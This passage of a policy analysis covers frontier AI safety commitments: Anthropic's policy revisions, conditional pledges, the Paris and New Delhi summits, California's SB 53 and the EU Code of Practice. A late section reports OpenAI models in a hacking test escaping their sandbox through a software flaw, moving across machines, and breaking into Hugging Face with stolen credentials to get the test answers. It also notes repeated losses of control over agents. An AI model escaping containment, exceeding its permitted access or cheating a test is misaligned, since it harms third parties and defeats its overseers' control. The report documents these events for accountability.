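Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. It applies if the company has built, or is about to build, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The company would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so. The narrower promise is much easier to keep because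 a company that is clearly ahead has time to spare.

A change to Anthropic's policy shows how much depends on self-assessment. The old policy required the company to explain publicly how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a more distant one and dropped the obligation. However, Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which the threshold did not require.

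Other revisions loosened the policy in smaller ways. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed some tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first put its stricter safeguards into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its stricter security standard had to stop. Each change may have had good technical reasons, and the public knows about the changes only because Anthropic keeps a record. Stelling and colleagues found that some other companies had weakened commitments without clear justification.

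#### Was the revision a breach or an honest correction?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy, but that people could easily get the impression the company had bound itself. Williams and Freund are more critical. They write that many people believed the promise was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them, so it gained the reputation of having made a firm promise while remaining free to change it.

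Even so, they came to view the revision more favourably than they had at first. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would break under pressure. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger enormous costs. In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, against which it grades itself, and a risk report every three to six months that covers some models it uses only internally.

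Their main worry is that reporting high risk will cause less alarm than a pause would. If a leading company stopped work and gave up revenue, governments would have strong evidence that it believed its own warnings. Describing the danger and releasing the model anyway is much weaker evidence. The new reports also rely largely on the company's own account, since outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but the reviewers do not judge the results. Certification in the chemical industry had the same limitation, and it had no measurable effect on emissions.

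The revision is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text. Anthropic met the requirement to announce and explain changes, and did so more fully than most. But the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic could reply that a company may choose its own thresholds and consider other risk factors. On that reading, a company can always avoid a breach by moving the threshold, and the promise to stop means very little.

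The old policy did have practical effects. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, to meet the policy's standard on chemical and biological weapons. It began using them in May 2025, and some other companies have since adopted similar ones. This is Anthropic's own account, but the safeguard is specific, costs money to run, and came after the written standard. It is better evidence for the value of frameworks than for the value of the summit, because Anthropic had its policy eight months before Seoul.

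### Promises that depend on rivals

When Google updated its framework in the week of the Seoul deadline, it recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It reasoned that some protections do society little good unless every capable developer has them. Meta promised to secure its most dangerous models as far as was "commercially practicable", a condition about its own business rather than its rivals' conduct.

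In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm that the situation has really changed, publicly announce the reduction, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasoned that strict safeguards on its own models prevent less harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. These conditions are stricter than Google's, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

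By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. By METR's count, these were four of the six companies whose frameworks had thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development. The institute's index did not cover the other two, Microsoft and G42.

This is roughly what one would expect from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's tariff example. Publishing a framework requires little of a company, and most signatories did it. A leading developer that paused could lose its position, and nothing in the Seoul text would compensate it or punish a rival that carried on. In principle, the commitments should have eased this problem, because all the companies made the same promise and none would have had to stop alone. But Anthropic assumes in its argument that it can't count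 on the others to keep that promise.

There is a sound case for conditional promises, because a company that promises to match its rivals' safeguards gives them a reason to be careful that an unconditional promise does not. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor with more effective safeguards, if the cost is comparable. If several developers made the same promise, one company's improvement could spread to the rest.

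The same mechanism can also lower safety standards. Each company may truthfully claim that its new model adds little to the danger its competitors' models already pose, but together they may create a risk that none of them would have accepted alone. One careless developer is enough to start this, even if it has signed nothing. DeepSeek and Alibaba are outside the Seoul commitments, so a signatory could cite their conduct to justify relaxing its own safeguards without anyone having broken a promise.

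Conditional promises also require companies to know what their rivals are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply and will have to use its best judgement. A company under commercial pressure is likely to suspect the worst of its competitors. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Neither company specified who would verify compliance.

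## The Paris summit of 2025 and the New Delhi summit of 2026

The French and Indian governments involved far more people in their summits than Britain had at Bletchley Park. France consulted more than 11,000 people before the Paris summit in February 2025, and India recorded about 600,000 participants in New Delhi a year later. Over the same period, governments asked less of AI companies. Neither summit had a system for checking whether companies had kept their earlier promises, and the main company pledge in New Delhi was about usage statistics and language tests.

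### What France asked the public

From 16 September to 4 November 2024, people could go online to propose ways of making AI serve the public good and vote on each other's proposals. According to the organisers' report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), 11,661 people took part. They cast 121,325 votes and submitted 575 proposals, of which the organisers accepted 502.

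Voters could support a proposal, oppose it or stay neutral. The organisers grouped the proposals with more than 63 per cent support into 15 popular ideas. They also found nine controversial ideas among proposals with less than 55 per cent support and more than 20 per cent opposition.

Several of the popular ideas would restrict AI. Participants wanted to monitor its spread and keep it under human control (34 proposals), confine it to particular uses and sectors (27), agree on global ethical rules (20) and strengthen the law, for example through a dedicated public agency (12). They disagreed about spending money to make AI free for everyone, using it to guide public policy, and banning it altogether. Participants were self-selected, so the results don't show what the French public, or any other, thought.

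The Future Society, a non-profit, ran a parallel consultation with more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific bodies, according to its *Citizens and Experts Unite*. It sorted their requests under five headings: global governance, shared safety standards, education, the environment and public-interest uses of AI. The experts were more specific than the citizens. Under safety standards, for instance, they asked for a report card on AI companies' commitments.

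### How much of this reached the declaration

In Paris, 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The full text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, can be set beside the main requests:

| Request | Who made it | What the signatories agreed |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific cooperation on AI risks | Experts | Reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel |
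| Ways for civil society and the Global South to take part | Experts | Recognised the need for inclusive dialogue, without a mechanism |
| A report card on companies' commitments | Experts | Nothing |
| Clear thresholds for oversight | Experts | Nothing |
| A task force on disruption to jobs | Experts | A network of observatories to study AI and work |
| A public ranking of AI by environmental impact | Experts | Welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use |
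| Mandatory efficiency standards | Experts | Nothing |
| AI for public-interest purposes | Both | A platform and incubator for public-interest AI |
| Stronger laws on the use of AI | Citizens | Nothing |
| Limits on where AI may be used | Citizens | Nothing |

The signatories took up a fair share of the requests to study or support something, but none of those that would have graded companies or obliged them to do anything.

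Even where the declaration matches a request, the consultation may not be the reason. The plan for a scientific panel was already in the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly had adopted, and governments could easily have decided that AI should serve the public interest without consulting 11,000 people.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) write in *For People, Planet, and Progress* that Britain did not sign the declaration because it "did not provide clarity on global governance" and did too little about national security. They infer the American position from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he urged governments to talk more about the opportunities of AI and warned that excessive European regulation could impede innovation.

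The declaration imposed no duties on companies, so signing it would have required very little of the United States or Britain. Their absence still weakened it, because many of the leading developers are American and Britain does much of the testing.

### Who got to speak in Paris

The consultation did not guarantee anyone a place at the summit. Access Now, a digital rights group that attended, complained in *AI Action Summit* that the organisers had invited few civil society organisations to the official event, especially from the Global South. It said the summit "seemingly prioritized platforming representatives from tech companies" and that this made the conversation unbalanced. Access Now gave no count of speakers, so it is hard to say how unbalanced the programme was.

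Some civil society groups did attend the Paris summit. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the free copyright licences of the same name, was an official participant, according to its *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society's (Possible) Impact* (2025). Many others met elsewhere in the city. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by CSIS, reports around 100 side events over about ten days, some of which the French government organised.

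### What the figure of 600,000 includes

The New Delhi summit was the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation. The Tribune (2026) reported official figures of about 600,000 people in person and more than 900,000 cumulative views online. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) compare this with just over 1,000 participants in Paris and 100 at Bletchley Park.

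The comparison is skewed in New Delhi's favor because the summit was also a trade exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors, and the public could visit for the first couple of days. The number of participants presumably includes people who only visited the exhibition as well as ministers who negotiated the declaration. It is good evidence of public interest in AI, but weak evidence of how many people took part in discussing how to govern it.

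### A declaration that more countries could sign

By early March, India's technology ministry counted 92 countries and international organisations that had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, up from 60 signatories in Paris. The 92 included the United States, Britain, China and Russia.

Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in the Paris text and none in New Delhi's, where governments wrote of "secure and trusted AI" instead. One of the New Delhi summit's seven working groups, called Safe and Trusted AI, proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems. The summit's list of outcomes includes a "Trusted AI Commons", apparently the same project under a new name.

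Counting words is a crude test, because a government can worry about the same dangers under another heading. Britain's institute, for example, kept testing models after "Security" replaced "Safety" in its name. But the endorsements committed governments to little. A draft that the Council of the EU published before the summit described the guidelines and principles as "voluntary and non-binding". The United States signed in the same week that Michael Kratsios, the White House's representative, told the summit "we totally reject global governance of AI", as Perrigo (2026) reports in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*. The text contained no system of international checks, which a government holding that position would not have endorsed.

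### What the companies promised in New Delhi

Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. They made two promises, which Kumar (2026) describes in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*:

1. To publish statistics on how people use their AI systems, based on anonymised and aggregated data, so that governments can better understand the effects on jobs, skills and the economy.
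2. To work together on evaluating AI systems in different languages and cultures, including by developing tools and benchmarks for languages that existing tests neglect.

*The Big Picture* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, names 11 of the signatories. Seven are international companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four, BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket, are Indian. None of the 11 is Chinese. China was nearly absent from the summit, which coincided with the Chinese New Year.

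Neither promise covers dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights or the conditions for releasing a model. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that the official outcome left out risks such as child safety and loss of control, which people had discussed "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful. "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign," he told Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, and he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

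The promises could still be useful. Only the companies know in detail how people use their systems, and that information could help governments plan for changes in employment. Better tests in neglected languages might also uncover failures that English tests miss.

The commitments probably required little change from the companies, though, which makes them shallow in Downs and colleagues' terms. Sarvam had just launched models for 22 Indian languages, so it needed to test in those languages whether or not it signed anything. Cohere's research arm was promoting models that cover more than 70 languages. In the same week, Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and announced work on locally relevant evaluations with three Indian organisations. India had become Anthropic's second-largest market, so the company had good commercial reasons to check that its product worked for customers there.

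### The day the chief executives came

The chief executives and Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke on 19 February, the fourth day. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, write that "civil society was not permitted to attend" that day. They work for the Global Network Initiative, a human rights coalition that includes technology companies, and for a research centre at National Law University Delhi. They had organised their own event around the summit.

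Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, made the same complaint at the summit. According to Alanoca and Okolo, she praised the organisers for opening the event to a wider community but found it odd that they kept civil society out of the main discussions when the chief executives were there. She spoke on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

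Perrigo gives a less pointed explanation, which is that organisers restricted entry to the whole venue at short notice, apparently for security reasons. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spoke in a hall that was more than half empty, so the restriction may have kept out many people besides civil society groups. Security was a serious concern with some 20 national leaders in the building. But the hall had room for a few dozen civil society delegates, and the organisers could have vetted them in advance, as they must have done for everyone else there.

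The organisers presented the summit as open. At a briefing the next day, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the quality of participation "phenomenal", said that the government believed in taking feedback, and pointed to the involvement of 250,000 students. Vaishnaw also accused the opposition Congress party of trying to disrupt the event. Digital Watch's summary, *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), includes no explanation for the restriction on the fourth day.

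### Attending, speaking and changing the text

Both sides in this dispute can be right, because the organisers counted people and sessions, while their critics wanted a say over the agenda and the outcome.

| Form of participation | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | By invitation, with few civil society groups at the main event | Open to the public at first, but closed to civil society on the fourth day |
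| Speaking time | Mostly for companies, according to Access Now | Civil society sessions on the main programme and at side events |
| Say over the agenda | Consultations, a steering committee and working groups | Working groups, expert groups and accredited events before the summit |
| Influence on the text | Some requests for research and support, none that would bind companies | Little that anyone has traced to civil society |

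New Delhi offered more than Paris on the first two. Hickok and colleagues acknowledge this, and their own event brought together over 400 people from universities, companies, governments and civil society. But they object that the host decided how far inclusion went, so its terms "weren't negotiated; they were granted". On the fourth day, for example, the organisers were able to withdraw access without consulting the people who lost it.

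The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, reviewed the summit's agenda. Alanoca and Okolo cite this review as evidence that the programme about "democratising" AI left little room to discuss accountability or who holds power over the technology.

Influence on the text is the hardest to establish, because governments rarely explain where a sentence came from. The best example is a pledge from Paris protecting data enrichment workers, the people who label and check the data used to train AI. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies and civil society groups, said its guidelines had informed the pledge. This is Partnership on AI's own account, but anyone can compare the two documents.

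New Delhi's emphasis on usage data also reflected the organisation's research, but this is weaker evidence because companies and governments had their own reasons to be interested in the subject. In both cases, the successful organisation already worked closely with industry, unlike most of the groups that complained of exclusion.

### The hands on the stage

The New Delhi commitments became known mainly for a group photograph. The minister, Vaishnaw, announced them in a speech of under three and a half minutes, according to Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). He introduced "two significant commitments", then listed a third and a fourth that repeated parts of the second. He called the company leaders to the stage by their first names, and Modi joined them for the photograph.

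Modi took the hands of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google and beckoned all 13 technology leaders to raise their hands in a chain, "like theater actors at the end of a show" (Fortune, 2026). Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run rival companies, were standing side by side. They avoided each other's hands for several seconds and then raised their fists. Altman said afterwards that he "didn't know what was happening".

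Hickok and colleagues described the summit's "lasting image" as a prime minister holding hands with the heads of mostly American companies, all of them men. They also warned that without monitoring, summit commitments "risk becoming performative". According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism for failing to deliver binding human rights safeguards* (2026), Amnesty International said that the summit had produced no concrete commitments to stop harmful uses of AI, and that voluntary pledges do not substitute for enforceable rules.

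The phrase "photo ops" comes from Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, who was partly defending the summit. He told Nolan that anyone who saw only the photo ops would think the summit was all about Silicon Valley, but that away from the cameras there was "real hunger" to build open-source AI suited to local cultures.

A silly photograph doesn't make a pledge worthless. Whether it is fair to call the summits mere publicity depends on what they did about old and new promises.

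### Did anyone check the promises?

Paris was the obvious occasion for a review, because the safety frameworks promised in Seoul were due by then. In the declaration, governments commended the earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but did not record which companies had kept them. Two months earlier, the experts had requested a report card that would have done so. Outside groups such as METR and the Midas Project ended up tracking compliance instead.

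The New Delhi summit did no better. Perrigo noticed that the new commitments made no overt mention of earlier summits' efforts to address AI risks. Hickok and colleagues found no framework for tracking progress from one summit to the next. They blame the way the series is run, with no secretariat, each host starting afresh, and little advance notice of who will host next.

After the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI announced that it would track past and future summit commitments. It wrote in *Building Momentum* that people must be able to state what was agreed at each summit "and exactly where we stand on implementation". Perhaps the strongest support for the critics is that a non-profit had to volunteer for this after four summits. The work may also be awkward, since some of the companies that made the commitments are its partners.

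Under the New Delhi pledge, companies are to publish their usage statistics by the next summit and report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, according to The Asia Group. The framework grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Brookings explains that companies use it to describe how they govern AI and manage its risks, and that the OECD publishes their reports and analyses the combined data. The first 19 companies' responses appeared in April 2025, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

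Because the first promise has a deadline, anyone can check whether each of the 13 companies has published something by the time the Geneva summit opens in 2027. But the promise sets no minimum, so a company could comply by publishing a single chart of its choosing. The reporting framework also relies on companies' reports about themselves, and it covers governance and risk management, which makes it an odd place for statistics on how people use chatbots. No outside body is responsible for checking the numbers, and a company that publishes none faces no penalty.

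The Paris declaration is vaguer about follow-up. Its signatories said they looked forward to following up on their commitments at several coming events, including a summit in Kigali and a UN agency's annual AI conference, but they set no deadlines.

At the briefing in New Delhi, journalists asked Vaishnaw how voluntary commitments would turn into action. He replied that the summit had produced "real action, real MOUs, real understanding", meaning agreements between particular organisations. He was describing these agreements rather than the pledges he was asked about, though the agreements may have been the more important result.

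### What large summits build

A big summit brings together people who would otherwise not meet, and some of the projects they start there outlast the event. In Paris, governments and other funders launched Current AI, an initiative to pay for AI in the public interest. Access Now welcomed the initiative but called the summit a missed opportunity. In New Delhi, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere formed a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI to do safety research suited to developing countries. Partnership on AI says it identified a gap in policy on AI assurance (checking AI systems) at the Paris summit, worked on it with other organisations for a year and released a report in New Delhi. None of these projects required a company to promise anything, and in a few years anyone can check whether the fund has spent its money and the network has published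 research.

The investment figures need more careful reading. Vaishnaw said India could expect more than $200 billion in AI and related technology over the next two years. Two Indian conglomerates pledged $210 billion between them, but over longer periods, with Reliance to spend $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. According to The Asia Group, Microsoft had already announced its $50 billion plan for the Global South. As with safety pledges, a host can count investments that companies already intended to make.

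Summits also attract attention, which matters if public pressure makes companies keep their commitments. In his New Delhi speech, Altman said that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and warned that AI could lead to a global totalitarian regime. Such a warning from the head of a leading developer, at an event attended by many national leaders, makes it harder for governments to claim later that they did not know about the risks.

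However, attention is hard to use, even when it is easy to count. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported that India set a Guinness World Record when 250,946 people took a "Responsible AI" pledge within 24 hours. Far more people made this voluntary commitment than any other in the summit series, but there is no way to find out who kept it.

After Paris, European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits because the meetings had achieved so few tangible results. They said they would rather put their energy into existing work at the United Nations and elsewhere.

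## Pledges turned into law in California and the European Union

While the AI summits asked less of companies, California and the European Union made some of the companies' earlier promises compulsory. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide how demanding it is. The EU sets legal duties for general-purpose models and offers companies an optional code of practice that explains how to meet them. Both laws give a public authority powers that no pledge provides, but it is much less certain that either has made companies act differently.

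### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A covered developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the law's duties.

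A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and manages the models it uses only internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The developer must review the framework every year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them.

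The state's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of confidential report. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must tell it about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering one, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot request these reports. From 2027 the office must give legislators and the governor an annual anonymised summary of the incidents.

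SB 53 also forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, and only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

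The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

### A summit promise beside the law

The duty to have a framework closely matches what companies promised in Seoul in 2024:

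| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Promised by February 2025 | Required of large developers |
| Following it | Promised | Required, with no false statements about compliance |
| Thresholds | The company sets them | The company sets them |
| Changing the framework | The company announces the change and gives reasons | The company publishes the change and a justification within 30 days |
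| If no safeguard is sufficient | The company will not develop or deploy the model | No duty to stop, unless the company's own framework contains one |
| Penalty for a breach | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

California's SB 53 makes companies' safety frameworks legally binding but does not require the hardest promise, which is to pause. A company that includes this promise must keep it, but can later remove it if it explains why. Anthropic removed its promise in February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect.

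The law is stricter than the Seoul text about timing. A large developer must publish its safety report before or when it deploys a frontier model, whereas Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. The law does not count a release as deployment if the release is primarily for developing or evaluating the model, so a company could still argue, as Google did, that a release was only experimental. That argument would be hard to defend for a model that anyone can use in a free app.

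### How the bill became weaker

California's legislature had first passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have made developers hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Penalties could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for repeat offences. Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law about only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

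SB 53 was narrower from the start, and legislators narrowed it further "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Finally, they limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

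The civil society groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Unions, other civil society groups and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the state's chamber of commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributed the weakening to industry lobbying.

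Civil society groups had more influence over this bill than over any summit text. They helped start it, and it became law, though without the audits. Industry's influence is unusually easy to trace because the committee's list compares the versions of the bill and includes a reason for the changes.

### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, barely a month after California's law took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. The dispute was about a single phrase in OpenAI's framework, as Nolan (2026) describes in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

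OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

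OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the new model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, thought the documents were not ambiguous at all.

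The same argument could have arisen under the Seoul commitments, but under SB 53 a public authority could settle it. Because the law requires a company to comply with its own framework, a court might have to decide what a phrase in a company's policy means, and OpenAI had to defend its reading on legal grounds. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so outsiders could not tell whether the state had cleared OpenAI, was still looking into the complaint or had ignored it.

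Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Johnston said a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, describe it honestly and not violate it.

### An attack that OpenAI did not have to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports OpenAI's account of what happened next. The models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software packages, and used it to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts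 AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only days later.

SB 53 names autonomous hacking and escape from control among the dangers of AI. Yet the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior".

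KQED reads that last exception as covering OpenAI's test, which is debatable, since OpenAI was measuring hacking and not deception. But the attack did not meet the other three definitions because of how legislators wrote them, having narrowed some to satisfy the bill's opponents. Near-misses are often the most useful incidents to learn from, because investigators can find the fault before anyone is hurt, but SB 53 mostly requires companies to report incidents only after an injury.

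Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong, but by September, Pho reported, he was calling the choice of the narrower law a mistake. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but said in August 2026 that the law should go further (Fortune, 2026). One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November. It called the attack "entirely foreseeable", Huo reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

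The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It says OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and missed or ignored signs weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

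The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. SB 53 may still become relevant, because a breach of another statute can support an unfair competition claim. But the state did not need an AI law to argue that a company had misled people about its safety practices. A voluntary promise can acquire legal weight in this way, because once a company tells customers that it tests its models securely, a consumer protection authority can ask whether that is true.

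The investigation has already produced information that no pledge had. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Brennan Center could not make companies answer its questions about their election pledge. Legal powers also have limits. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents.

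### The EU's legal duties and its optional code

In the EU's AI Act, by contrast, legislators wrote the duties themselves. Since 2 August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate and red-team it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

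By default, the EU places a model in the systemic-risk category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes, EU regulators can also consider other criteria, such as the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to dangerous models below the threshold. California has no comparable way to include a model trained with less computing.

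The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains in detail how to assess a systemic risk, which the Act does not. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they are complying with the Act. Companies that refuse still have the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way.

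Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A company that declined to sign at the summits was outside the agreement, but Meta still has to meet the same legal duties as its rivals, without an agreed method of proving that it has.

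The safety chapter keeps more of the Seoul commitments than SB 53 does. Signatories must write a framework and may proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they set in advance. This resembles the promise to stop and has the same weakness, because the company chooses the criteria. But signatories must also give their frameworks and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, whose staff can question the company's judgement.

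The Code also defines a serious incident more broadly. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one was injured. The attack on Hugging Face might well have qualified under that wording, although OpenAI could have disputed how far the duty applies to models it had not released.

Since the frameworks go to a regulator, the public may not see them. Mistral has still not published the framework it promised in Seoul, but it may have given one to the AI Office. That would satisfy the Code but not the earlier promise.

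The Act delayed the Commission's power to enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but the proposal would not change the starting date for general-purpose models.

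### Who wrote the Code

Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting in September 2024, including representatives of AI companies, other businesses, universities, rights holders and civil society. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, and participants commented on each. The final version came out more than two months after the deadline of 2 May 2025.

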